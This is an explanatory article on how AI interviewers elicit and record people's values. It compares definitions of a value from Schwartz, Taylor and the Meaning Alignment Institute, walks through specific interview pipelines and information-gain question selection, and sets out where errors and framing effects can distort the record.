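# Using AI interviewers to learn what people value, and how reliable the answers are across populations

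## What eliciting a value means, and what counts as a value

Value elicitation is any procedure that gets people to express their values in a form that can be recorded. Psychologists mostly use questionnaires, while qualitative researchers use long conversations. In the last few years, some qualitative researchers have used large language models, the text-generating AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to conduct these conversations. An AI interviewer is such a model that holds an open-ended conversation under a researcher's instructions, asks follow-up questions and leaves a record for analysis.

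Social scientists want such records because they study what populations care about and why. People who build AI systems want them because a system can only serve people's values if somebody has first found out what those values are. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that obeying the user is not enough. For example, a model that helps one party win votes could, under competitive pressure, produce persuasion so strong that it damages public debate for everyone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that what people want tends to get lost as it passes up through institutions. A user's desire for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for the platform, then ad impressions for advertisers, then quarterly revenue in the market.

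In everyday use, a value is something a person treats as important for its own sake when making choices. Researchers use more precise definitions but disagree about them. The choice of definition determines what an interviewer should ask and what would count as an error in the resulting record.

### Many people or long answers

In a closed survey, everyone gets the same questions and answer options. This is cheap and lets researchers compare thousands of people across groups, countries and years. But respondents can only choose among answers the researcher thought of beforehand. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, call this the streetlight problem, and point out that the listed options can also suggest considerations that respondents never had in mind. In an open interview, people answer in their own words and the interviewer can ask follow-up questions,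 but skilled interviewers are expensive, so samples stay small.

Wuttke and colleagues illustrate the loss with three imaginary respondents who choose the same anti-immigration number on a survey scale. One recently struggled to find an apartment and is thinking about the housing shortage in her city. Another speaks warmly of his immigrant colleagues and reconciles this with his position by drawing his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third has thought little about the subject and, when probed, turns out to have absorbed her view from her family.

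A language model that can ask follow-up questions seems to remove the need to choose between scale and depth, since one program can hold hundreds of conversations at once. In autumn 2025, Wuttke and colleagues interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for typed interviews and GPT Realtime for spoken ones. The same people also answered every migration question from the German Longitudinal Election Study. The transcripts contained reasoning that this long set of questions missed, including quite different ideas of what migration is like among people with similar survey scores.

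Some of the trade-off remains, because a survey question can stay the same for decades, while an AI interviewer changes when its underlying model does. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the German fieldwork began. When the team tried it with their existing instructions, it lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews ran much too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. They recommend using the method alongside surveys, which remain better for quick facts and for comparison over time.

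An opinion is also different from a value. Trouble finding an apartment may explain a person's view on immigration, but it is not yet something they hold dear, so an interviewer has to know when to keep asking and when to stop. Edelman and colleagues argue that clarifying questions alone are not enough, because without some commitment about what counts as a value, the model has no criterion for judging whether it has recorded one adequately, however many questions it asks.

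### Reliability, validity and coverage

Three terms from measurement theory recur in any argument about such records, and a bathroom scale can illustrate all three. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same person agree. A reliable scale shows the same weight when someone steps on it three times in a minute. Validity, or accuracy, is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A scale that always shows 72 kilograms for a person who weighs 68 is reliable but not valid. Coverage is how closely the people measured match the population the researcher describes. Weighing only the people at a gym will not give the average weight of the town, even if the scale is perfect.

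A measurement of someone's values can't be checked against an agreed standard, as a measurement of weight can. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the textbook account of validity, in which a measure is valid if it captures the intended "construct", the abstract attribute the tester has in mind. People who disagree about what a value is will therefore also disagree about which records of values are accurate.

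### Schwartz: goals that guide a life

Steinert (2023) notes in *Psychology and Value* that psychologists distinguish "value", a quality of an object, from "values", the broad goals and principles that guide a person. The best-known theory of values in the second sense is that of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats the theory's definition of values as "trans-situational goals" that vary in importance and guide the life of a person or group.

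Values are "trans-situational", meaning that they apply across situations. Someone who values security wants it at work, at home and at the national border, whereas an opinion about one border law concerns only that law. Schwartz (2022) uses this to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually attach to particular actions, objects or situations. Values also vary in importance. Almost any action serves some values at the expense of others, so the order of priority guides what people do. Two people who both care about tradition and pleasure may live very differently because they rank them differently.

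In his original 1992 theory, Schwartz derived ten values from three things that every human group has to cope with: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. The values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while opposite values, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), conflict. Because the circle is continuous, where a theorist divides it is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz wrote then that the division into ten was "arbitrary" and that a better one might replace it.

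Twenty years later, Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 values and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. They wanted narrower categories because the broader ones hid important differences. Security, for example, had covered both personal safety and the stability of society. When researchers measured the two separately in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted whether people saw immigration as harmful, but concern for personal safety did not.

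The current questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of the 19 values. Respondents rate how well each description fits them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* describes this format for the Polish version. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch examined answers from 53,472 people and found that the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most of them. Reliability here refers only to how consistent the answers to questions about the same value are with each other, not to whether people would give the same answers a second time.

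On this theory, a record of someone's values is accurate if it puts their priorities in the right order and that order helps to predict their attitudes and conduct. This gives an AI interviewer a clear target, because its estimates can be compared with the person's own questionnaire answers. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) made this comparison in *AI and My Values* with 20 people who had each texted a chatbot for about a month.

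The theory's main advantage is that it scores everyone on the same 19 scales, with decades of research on what high and low scores correlate with. But respondents cannot add a twentieth value, and the scores don't show what a person means by any of the 19. Schwartz also holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when a choice puts two cherished values in conflict. If he is right, people rating 57 descriptions without facing such a choice are partly guessing at what they value.

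### Taylor: what a person holds to be worthy

Klingefjord and colleagues summarize the philosopher Charles Taylor's view as saying that values are criteria used in choice "which are not merely instrumental". Their example is a person looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. The person checks whether a place is open and whether it allows the intimacy they value in a friendship. The restaurant must meet both criteria, but only intimacy is a value, because it is something the person wants to uphold or cherish.

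Taylor's own term is "strong evaluation", which means judging desires as higher or lower, noble or base. In *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Meijer (2018) traces how the term's meaning developed and illustrates it with a day at the beach. Someone who picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry is only weighing one appetite against another, which is weak evaluation. If the same person sees a child drowning and drops the ice cream to help, they are making a strong evaluation, because they see saving a life as worthier than eating and would rather be someone who wants to save it.

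The one-line definition doesn't exclude a taste for vanilla ice cream. Nobody eats vanilla as a means to something else, so the taste is "not merely instrumental", yet Taylor does not count it as a strong evaluation. An interviewer relying only on this definition would record many such tastes as values. Klingefjord and colleagues close the gap by adding that the criterion must connect the choice to something the person finds intrinsically beautiful, good or true, though they concede in a footnote that these distinctions are "a bit vague".

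Taylor's account suggests a test that a rating scale lacks, which is to ask people what it would mean to stop caring about something. Someone whose favorite flavor changes to strawberry has lost nothing, but someone who found that drowning children no longer moved them would be frightened by the change, and other people would think them brutish. If a person could stop caring about something without distress, it is probably a preference rather than a value.

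The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that the line between strong and weak evaluation is hard to draw, and that someone convinced of the superiority of their own style or social class would count as a strong evaluator. Taylor's defenders reply that he never meant every choice to involve strong evaluation, and that worth can be aesthetic as well as moral. Meijer accepts that the snob is a strong evaluator. The reply may well save the theory, but it doesn't much help an interviewer who hears "I like to dress well" and cannot tell from that sentence whether it expresses a whim or a standard the speaker lives by.

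A deeper difficulty is that Taylor distrusts the word "value". To him it suggests that people make their values up, and that those values have no basis beyond people having adopted them. He thinks strong evaluations are claims about what is worthy, and that their truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A person can then be wrong about what is worthy, and an interview can record their conviction accurately but can't check whether it is true. Researchers who build on Taylor use his account of how people choose but leave aside whether they choose rightly.

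### Attentional policies: what a person looks for

Taylor's definition does not tell anyone how to write a value down. Klingefjord and colleagues, who are at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, wanted a written form definite enough that a reader could judge a chatbot's reply by it. They drew on research that treats a decision as a series of small steps, at each of which a person keeps or discards an option after checking it for something. What the person checks for is open to report, and they build the definition up from there:

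- An *attentional policy* is a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice.
- A *constitutive* attentional policy is one that is not merely instrumental to the choice. The person considers attending to it to be part of living well.
- A *value* is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a shared choice context.

When someone is choosing a restaurant, "Is it open?" is an attentional policy. "Could we talk here without anyone hurrying us?" is also one, and it is constitutive if the person thinks that giving a friend that kind of time is part of a good life. A value is a few constitutive policies that belong together. It is written on a values card, which has a title, a short summary, and a list of what the person attends to.

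"Honesty" shows why this is useful. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could all go by that name. A person who lives by "Epistemic Humility" looks for doubts about a claim that come from the limits of the methods behind it, and for the boundary between fact and speculation. Someone who lives by "Honest Exchange" looks for phrasings that will not mislead the other party, and for openings for them to share what they know. Someone who lives by "Embodied Authenticity" attends to bodily sensations of openness or constriction, and to chances to speak from the heart when it feels risky. A scientist who hedges every sentence and a friend who blurts out the truth at dinner may both say that they value honesty, but they would disagree about how to write a paper together. Schwartz's 19 values do not include any of these three kinds of honesty.

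On this definition, a card is accurate if a stranger who followed it would notice what its owner notices. Klingefjord and colleagues include this standard in their rule for merging two people's cards. People instructed by either card must attend to exactly the same things, each owner must feel that the other's card fully captures what they care about, the cards must be similarly detailed, and both owners would have to regard any remaining difference as an oversight. The researchers collected participants' endorsements, meaning statements that a card represents them, but did not observe what anyone attended to during an actual choice. Endorsement shows that people recognise themselves in a card, but they also recognise themselves in horoscopes, so it does not establish that the card is accurate.

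A value in this format is specific enough to check against a model's reply. A reader can tell whether the reply leaves an opening for the other person, which isn't possible with a word like "justice". Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that a value in this form is somewhat harder to fake, since only someone who has chosen by it knows the details. But Schwartz observes that values mostly operate outside awareness, and a report of what one attends to can be no more accurate than one's memory of attending to it. The same observation is a good reason to ask about hard choices, when people become aware of their values. People are also not used to talking about values this way, so the interviewer has to guide them and may help form the value it records. Edelman and colleagues favour structured definitions of this kind, but list "still mostly theoretical" among the definitions' problems.

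The definitions also give different results in particular cases, such as wealth. Schwartz includes control of material resources among the 19 basic values, so a person who rates a description about being rich as "very much like me" holds that value. Edelman and colleagues give acquiring wealth as an example of what value elicitation should leave out, because it only serves some further end. They liken their approach to a grammar, which constrains how people may express a value and leaves open which values they hold. The comparison is a little generous, because someone who thinks that building a fortune is a fine way to spend a life cannot express that as a value unless the interviewer can find something else that the fortune is for.

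### Preferences, goals, rules and slogans

When someone asks people about their values, they usually answer with something else. The restaurant can serve again to show the differences.

| Kind of statement | What it records | Choosing a restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which option a person picks over another | "The Italian place rather than the Thai one" |
| Goal | An outcome the person is trying to reach | "A table by eight" |
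| Rule | What to do, whatever the circumstances | "Never let a guest pay" |
| Slogan | A side, or a group the person belongs to | "Eat local" |
| Value | What makes the choice worth caring about | "Somewhere we can be close again" |

Schwartz defines values as goals, but only very broad ones that a person never finishes pursuing. Getting a table by eight for dinner with a friend is a strategy rather than a value, and the person can drop it as soon as another evening would serve the friendship better.

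The main alternative to values is preferences. Economists have built theories of welfare on them, and AI companies train chatbots by having people compare pairs of replies. Preferences are easy to collect and analyze mathematically, and researchers can test a record of them by checking whether it predicts what the person will pick. Using preferences also appears to spare researchers from judging what is worth wanting. Edelman and colleagues object that a preference bundles everything that went into a choice. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the reason was ambition or family expectations. Economists have proposed repairs, such as discounting choices that people make while addicted or badly informed, but someone must then decide what counts as addiction or enough information, and can't do so from the preferences alone. Researchers also make a judgement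 about what matters when they choose which few of the endless possible comparisons to present. These objections seem right, though they count more against preferences as a complete theory than against using them as one source of evidence.

Rules and slogans both fail as statements of what people value, rules because they conflict and slogans because they are vague. Klingefjord and colleagues asked people how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. "Pro-choice" is a rule, and "freedom" is the vague word behind it. Restated as a criterion of choice, it became whether the reply encourages her to make her own decision without imposing another agenda. The opposing rule, "follow the word of the religious leader", became whether the reply could help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A single reply could satisfy both criteria even though the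 rules conflict, which makes the method attractive to anyone who hopes to combine many people's values. But the criteria no longer record the disagreement over whether abortion is permissible, and some participants will feel that this was the only thing that mattered.

Slogans are even harder to interpret, because people can use the same words for different purposes. Someone who says "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police", two examples from Edelman and colleagues, may be expressing a worked-out position on child welfare or public safety, or may only be showing which side they are on.

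"Sources of meaning" are closely related to values, and writers use the phrase loosely. In the ordinary sense, they are the parts of life in which a person finds something worthwhile, such as family, faith or a craft. A value is narrower, because it concerns what the person looks for and protects there. Two people may both name family, but one attends to whether the children feel free to disagree and the other to whether the grandparents still get a visit on Sundays. Klingefjord and colleagues combine the two ideas, describing a values card as what is "important or meaningful" to someone in a particular context. Psychologists often keep them apart. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* treats meaning in life as a separate variable that links a person's values to their well-being. Asking "what gives your life meaning?" is therefore a useful start, but the interviewer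 will still have to ask what the person cares about in the source they name.

### "Abortion is murder" as a starting answer

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of their 500 American participants arrived at a values card, including people who opened with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The interviewer was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They print in full the conversation with the participant whose first answer about abortion was rated the most ideological by their software. The participant began by telling the girl to do what Jesus would want and warning her that she would be committing murder.

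The interviewer asked the participant for a decision from her own life. She said that she once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself at the time. Looking back, she remembered being scared and not considering the full outcome of her actions. She said she now thinks about how others would feel and turns to the Bible for guidance. The model then produced a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. The things to attend to included feelings of "loyalty and blessing".

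Whether this card is accurate depends on how a value is defined. By Schwartz's definition, what the card says is probably accurate, since anyone would expect this participant to score high on tradition and the card suggests the same. It is less accurate as a list of what she attends to. She had spoken of fear, consequences and other people's feelings. Of these, the card includes only consequences, and only those of not following one's religion. It also adds loyalty and blessing, which she didn't mention.

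At first she approved the card on condition that the user was a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer answered that the card was only about her personal values, and that other people's beliefs would receive the same respect. She replied that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. Taylor's worry about the word "value" matters in practice here, because the woman was making a claim about what is true and the interviewer kept treating it as a fact about her. The interviewer asked once more whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The interviewer then thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

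## How an AI interviewer turns a conversation into a recorded value

The card about religious adherence came from a fixed sequence of steps that Klingefjord and colleagues built around GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. A participant picked a scenario and answered an opening question, then follow-ups until the model had enough material for a card. The participant could then ask for changes. Software also compared each card with earlier participants' cards and sometimes replaced it with one of them.

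Other AI interviewers differ in detail, but each works from some kind of guide, chooses follow-up questions, decides when to stop and condenses the conversation. At each step, a person or a program selects or rewords what the participant said, which can introduce errors into the final record.

### The guide and the instructions

An interview guide lists the main questions and usually some probes, which are follow-up questions for answers that need them. For an AI interviewer, researchers put the guide into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the participant writes anything. They also add rules, such as asking one question at a time and not leading the participant. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites research in which different system prompts dramatically changed how the interviewer behaved and what it asked.

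Designers disagree about how much freedom the model should have. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) fixed the main questions and let the model write only the probes, so that the researchers could justify every topic. Their system gave separate instructions to three "agents", all running on OpenHermes 2.5, a small 2023 model derived from Mistral 7B. A classification agent judged whether the participant had already answered the next main question, and the system skipped the question if so. A reformulation agent reworded main questions to fit earlier answers, and a probing agent wrote the follow-ups. The platform in *AInterviewer* (2026) works similarly, and its model may reword or replace the guide's probes, which serve as examples.

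Skipping and rewording questions spares people some repetition, but the classification agent can mistakenly skip a question that a participant should have been asked. Because the reformulation agent rewords questions, two people may also have answered slightly different questions under the same heading.

Klingefjord and colleagues gave GPT-4 even more freedom in how it ran the interview. Their instructions contained an opening question, four follow-up strategies and a definition of a value. The instructions described the record the model had to fill in, but did not fix the course of the conversation.

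### The opening question

Each participant chose one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. The messages came from the Christian girl considering an abortion, a user asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used, and a parent complaining that a ten-year-old son refused to do his homework and spent all his time at the computer. The interviewer then asked how ChatGPT should respond, adding, "Say what you think should be considered in the response."

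That sentence prompts participants to give considerations instead of a verdict. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report on the same trial, justifies this choice on the grounds that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should reply, but agree much more about what it should take into account. However, the answers are about what a chatbot should attend to, which may not be what the participant attends to as a parent, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the best values for a model and for a person in the same situation can differ. The choice of scenarios also limits what can come up, since someone whose deepest concern is friendship or money had no obvious place to say so.

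### Four ways of getting behind a rule

Most people open with a rule, a goal or a slogan. The instructions gave GPT-4 four strategies for getting further:

- **Similar choices.** The interviewer usually starts by asking what the person pays attention to when choosing by the value they seem to be expressing.
- **The good behind a rule.** When the answer is a rule or a slogan, the interviewer asks what good thing the rule is there to enable.
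- **Personal history.** When the person can't say, the interviewer asks for a time when they lived by this value or a similar one, and what they paid attention to then.
- **Role models.** When no story comes to mind, the interviewer asks about someone the person admires for embodying the value, and what *that* person would pay attention to.

All four lead to the same question about attention, but some produce better evidence than others. Someone describing an admired grandmother has to guess what went on in her head, which is weaker evidence than a memory of their own decision, yet the finished card looks the same in both cases.

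Once the model has a list of things the person attends to, it is instructed to check that these matter to the person in themselves and are not merely instrumental to the choice. An item that fails this check does not belong on the card. The Meaning Alignment Institute also says the chatbot double-checks that it has not planted a value in someone's mind or settled on one that merely sounds good. But the same model proposes and checks the wording, so this safeguard is weaker than a second reader would be.

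### Another question, or enough?

After each answer, the interviewer must decide whether to ask a follow-up. Wuttke and colleagues told their model to consider whether the person had answered completely, whether anything needed clarifying, whether a deeper question would bring valuable insight, and whether it had already asked too many follow-ups on the topic. They also told it to ask gently about any contradictions. In *ConvScale* (2026), a separate "planner" decides what happens next. It reads the answer and returns one of three commands (follow up, next question, end), with a brief reason and an instruction for the interviewer.

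In the values trial, GPT-4 had a different stopping rule, which was to keep asking questions until it could confidently write a value in the card format. The model's confidence therefore determines when the interview ends, and a model can be confident too early, particularly when the first answers fit a familiar type.

The choice of follow-up also depends on which model is asking. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to trace how a model's own preferences about what to find out shape what it elicits. The interviewer also introduces its own wording. In the transcript with the religious participant, GPT-4 began nearly every message by restating her last answer in its own words, which she could then adopt or ignore.

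Shallow follow-ups are the best-documented fault. *SparkMe* (2026) includes a five-point scale on which experts can rate an interviewer's probing. The lowest score is for taking answers at face value, and the highest is for developing the important ones into accounts of reasons, consequences and trade-offs without steering the interviewee. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) asked 66 people in Brazil about spoken interviews with a customised ChatGPT. Although 91% rated the experience positively, 29% complained of generic questions, 29% of limited sensitivity to their answers and 27% of insufficient depth. The team had recommended ChatGPT in Thinking 5.5 mode, the newest model available at the time, but did not record which model people used. The interviews covered programming and project management, and probing is probably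 no easier when the subject is a person's values.

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned students to a typed interview with a person or with their small model, and analysed 41 interviews about seeking help with studies. The AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers and got about 65% more text from students. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few participants they could not rule out a gap of three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. On the first day, the system repeated itself and, in one interview, produced long off-topic passages, so the team discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system.

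### Writing the card, correcting it, merging it

When the questions end, a separate prompt turns the list of things the person attends to into a values card. The participant can ask for edits until satisfied. Ninety-seven percent of participants reached a card, which shows that the procedure nearly always produces a correctly formatted card. That is much easier than producing one that accurately captures what the person values.

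An appendix to their paper describes how the software checks for duplicate values. It keeps a pool of "canonical" cards, which is empty when the study begins. Before showing a participant the new card, the software searches the pool for similar ones, comparing only the lists of what people attend to, not the titles or summaries. It then prompts GPT-4 to judge whether any of these cards describes the same value. If one does, the participant sees that card and says how well it represents what they care about. If none does, the new card joins the pool.

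GPT-4 may merge two cards only under the strict rule described earlier: they must have the same objects of attention and similar detail, each owner must consider them a full match, and neither owner would defend any difference between them. A merger would lose nothing if GPT-4 applied this rule perfectly, but it has to predict from the text of the cards how two people would react, and only the newcomer is then asked. The procedure also favours early participants, since the first person to express a value sets the wording that later participants see.

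The trial ended with 85 distinct cards for about 500 people, or five or six people per card on average. When the researchers asked participants afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. The researchers hoped to reach 99% with further adjustments. Agreeing that a card represents you well is easier than picking it over your own, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how many participants would have picked the merged card.

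### An invented interview about homework

The following interview and its participant, Ana, are invented. The interviewer applies two of the four strategies, personal history and the good behind a rule, to the parenting scenario.

Ana first answers that the parent should take the computer away until the boy finishes his homework. This is a rule that a parent who cares about obedience or one who cares about sleep could have written.

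The interviewer asks what good the rule is meant to protect. Ana replies that children have to learn to finish things. She has now named a goal, and an interviewer in a hurry would write a card about discipline.

Instead, it asks about a time she faced something similar. Ana remembers when her daughter wanted to quit the violin. Ana sat in on a few practice sessions, noticed that the girl kept returning to one difficult tune she had chosen herself, and let her drop everything else in the book. The story changes what the interviewer can conclude about Ana's values, because she didn't enforce anything.

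Ana says that in those sessions she watched for whether the girl went back to a hard passage without being told to, and whether the girl was cross with the tune or with her mother. Ana also made sure the neighbours were out. A stranger could follow these criteria, unlike "finish things".

The interviewer then asks Ana which of them she would still care about if nothing practical depended on it. She drops the neighbours, since their absence mattered only because it made practice possible. She keeps the other two because she sees noticing such things as part of being a good mother.

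The model drafts a card called "Finding a Reason to Finish". Ana objects that the boy still has to do his homework, and the model adds a line about "ways to honour commitments without force". She accepts it, although the wording is softer than her objection.

Then the software searches the pool and finds "Igniting Curiosity", a real card from the trial. It lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. A strict reader would keep the cards separate, because a child can go back to a hard passage without her eyes lighting up. If a lenient reader merged them, Ana might well say that the card represents her, since she has nothing against curiosity, and the record would then contain nothing about finishing.

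### Anthropic Interviewer

Ana could see her card and object to it. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. Those participants had no such record to correct, because the aim was to describe groups. Anthropic Interviewer, which runs on the company's model Claude, works in three stages.

In the *planning* stage, researchers write a system prompt with their research goals, their hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafts the questions and the flow of the conversation, and the researchers edit the draft. In the *interviewing* stage, Claude holds a written conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each person, following the plan but adapting to the answers. According to Anthropic's later description of the tool, Claude uses the participant's own language. In the *analysis* stage, researchers work with Claude as it reads the transcripts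 against the plan and answers the research questions with illustrative quotations. A separate AI tool groups what people said into themes and counts how many people raised each one.

Counting how many interviews mention a theme is called coding, and with thousands of transcripts it largely determines what anyone learns from them. For example, coding produced the finding that 69% of the general sample mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work. That percentage depends on whether the coder counts a remark about a disapproving colleague as stigma. People find such judgements hard too. In the study by Guven and colleagues, two human coders scored how specific each answer was on a five-point scale. They gave the same score only 53% of the time, though they were within a point of each other 94% of the time.

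A model given the researchers' hypotheses at the planning stage can easily skew the interview toward topics related to them. Anthropic's researchers reviewed the plan, and they acknowledge that the results reflect the questions they chose and the patterns they looked for. They also note that a text interview misses tone of voice and facial expression.

On a seven-point scale, 97% of participants in Anthropic's interviews gave a 5 or higher for how well the conversation captured their thoughts, but they were not rating the themes, percentages and quotations that Claude and the researchers later produced from it. The card interview is better in this respect because participants can dispute what the system writes about them. Anthropic's design is better suited to finding out what a large group talks about, and it does not require anyone's remarks to be recorded as a value.

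### Choosing the question that should reveal the most

In both designs, the model chooses its next question without an explicit criterion. Other research tries to work out which question would be most informative.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask people informative questions about topics such as when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the version, GPT-4 made up cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open ones. After five minutes, both the participant and GPT-4 judged a set of new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's answers. The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions on the moral question, but the study was too small to show that they worked better than having people describe their views in a short paragraph.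 The researchers suggested that later systems should explicitly track their uncertainty.

The standard tool for this is *expected information gain*. Suppose θ is what the interviewer wants to know, q is a question it could ask and y is an answer it might get. Then:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y | q) · H(θ | y, q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. The formula takes the uncertainty before the question and subtracts the average uncertainty left after it, weighting each answer by its probability.

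Suppose an interviewer thinks a parent in the homework scenario values one of four things: discipline, curiosity, closeness to the son, or the son's independence. If all four are equally likely, the interviewer's uncertainty is 2 bits, the most that two yes-or-no questions could remove.

| Question | Who would answer yes | Average uncertainty left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want your son to do well? | All four | 2.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
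| Would it be enough if he worked only because you made him? | Discipline | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Would you mind if he spent his evenings programming his own game? | Discipline, closeness | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |

The question about the game has the highest expected gain because it splits the possibilities in half, assuming that parents answer in line with what they value. If one parent in ten gives the opposite answer to that question, perhaps because they dislike computer games, its expected gain falls to 0.53 bits and the question about making him work becomes the better choice. A question's expected gain therefore depends on how dependably people can answer it as well as how evenly it divides them.

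*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combined GPT-4 with a statistical model to learn which news articles people prefer. GPT-4 listed ten article features, such as discussing science. The statistical model estimated how much each feature mattered to the reader and picked the comparison expected to reveal the most about those preferences. GPT-4 then put that comparison into ordinary language. With roughly 40 people per version, this did better than leaving both the questions and the predictions to GPT-4. Participants who got GPT-4's own open questions found them repetitive, and one thought the chatbot had its own "agenda".

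In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) let the language model itself supply the possibilities and estimate the answers. They found that even GPT-4o often proposed possibilities that contradicted earlier answers, and became too confident too soon. Their program therefore discards contradictory possibilities before it scores new questions. In the guessing game Twenty Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over simply prompting the model.

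The method can also determine when to stop. The system in *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) chooses the question whose answer should best predict a person's other answers. It stops when the expected improvement in prediction from the best remaining question is only a small fraction of what was expected from the first. On existing World Values Survey answers from the United States and Britain, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement in prediction that all the answers would have given. The predictions came from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and the questions were all multiple choice.

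For values, the main weakness is that θ covers only the possibilities the interviewer has already considered, so it can calculate the gain only over those. If a mother's real worry is that her son hides at the computer because other children bully him, none of the four possibilities in the example fits her, but the calculation will still place her among those four. Closed surveys have the same streetlight problem. These systems also aim to predict choices, and they store weights or probabilities that the person would struggle to recognise or correct. They are probably most useful for picking among follow-ups once an open conversation has produced the candidates.

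### Where errors can enter

Each step in the table can distort the record without anyone noticing. The checks in the last column are suggestions, and most cost little.

| Step | Who selects or rewords what | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Guide and scenarios | Researchers decide which topics can come up | Give another group a different guide and compare |
| Main questions | The model skips or rewords some of them | Read what it skipped against the transcript |
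| Speech recognition | Software turns sound into text | Listen to a sample of recordings |
| Restatement | The interviewer sums up an answer in its own words | See who first used the words on the card |
| Follow-up | The model pursues one remark and drops others | Have a second reader mark missed openings |
| Stopping | The model decides it has heard enough | Ask the participant what is missing |
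| Instrumental check | The model strikes criteria off the list | Show the participant what it removed |
| Drafting | The model writes a title, a summary and a list | Trace each line to something the participant said |
| Correction | The model words the requested change | Compare the card before and after |
| Merging | An earlier participant's card replaces the new one | Show both without labels and ask which fits better |
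| Coding | A model chooses themes and decides who raised them | Have people code a sample independently |

Several of these checks, such as tracing each line of a card to something the participant said, require the full transcript, which researchers do not always have. Gheyi and colleagues collected only the summary that ChatGPT wrote at the end of each interview, which participants pasted into a form. One participant reported that the system had mistaken a cough for an answer. Of the 66 submissions, one contained only the chatbot's offer to organise some content, and two covered a different topic from the one named on the form. The researchers could see these faults, but they warn that the summaries may also have left out or rearranged what people said, and without the conversations they could not tell how often.

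## Whether the interview reports a value or helps to form it

Tracing a card back to the transcript shows who said what, but the participant may have first had the thought when the interviewer asked for it. Psychologists were arguing about this long before chatbots. Some hold that people already have their values and that a good question brings them out. Others hold that people often work out their answers during the questioning, so the questions partly determine the answers.

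### How a question could create an answer

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff put the problem in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* He described a range of positions between two extremes. At one extreme, people have "articulated values", meaning a ready answer to whatever a researcher might ask. At the other, they have only "basic values", a few general commitments from which they must derive everything more specific. The argument that people often construct their answers goes like this:

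1. Researchers can ask about far more choices than anyone has thought through, so nobody has a stored answer to all of them.
2. Someone without a stored answer works one out from general commitments, from memories and from whatever seems relevant at that moment.
3. The wording, order and format of the questions affect what seems relevant.
4. The answer therefore depends partly on the questions.
5. If two equally reasonable ways of asking produce conflicting answers, and nothing else about the person shows which is right, then the person had no settled answer to report.

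The best-known evidence for the third and fourth steps comes from gambling. In a typical pair of bets, one gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1. The other gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50. On average they are worth almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that many people would rather play the safer bet but ask a higher price for the riskier one. They argued that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. They later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

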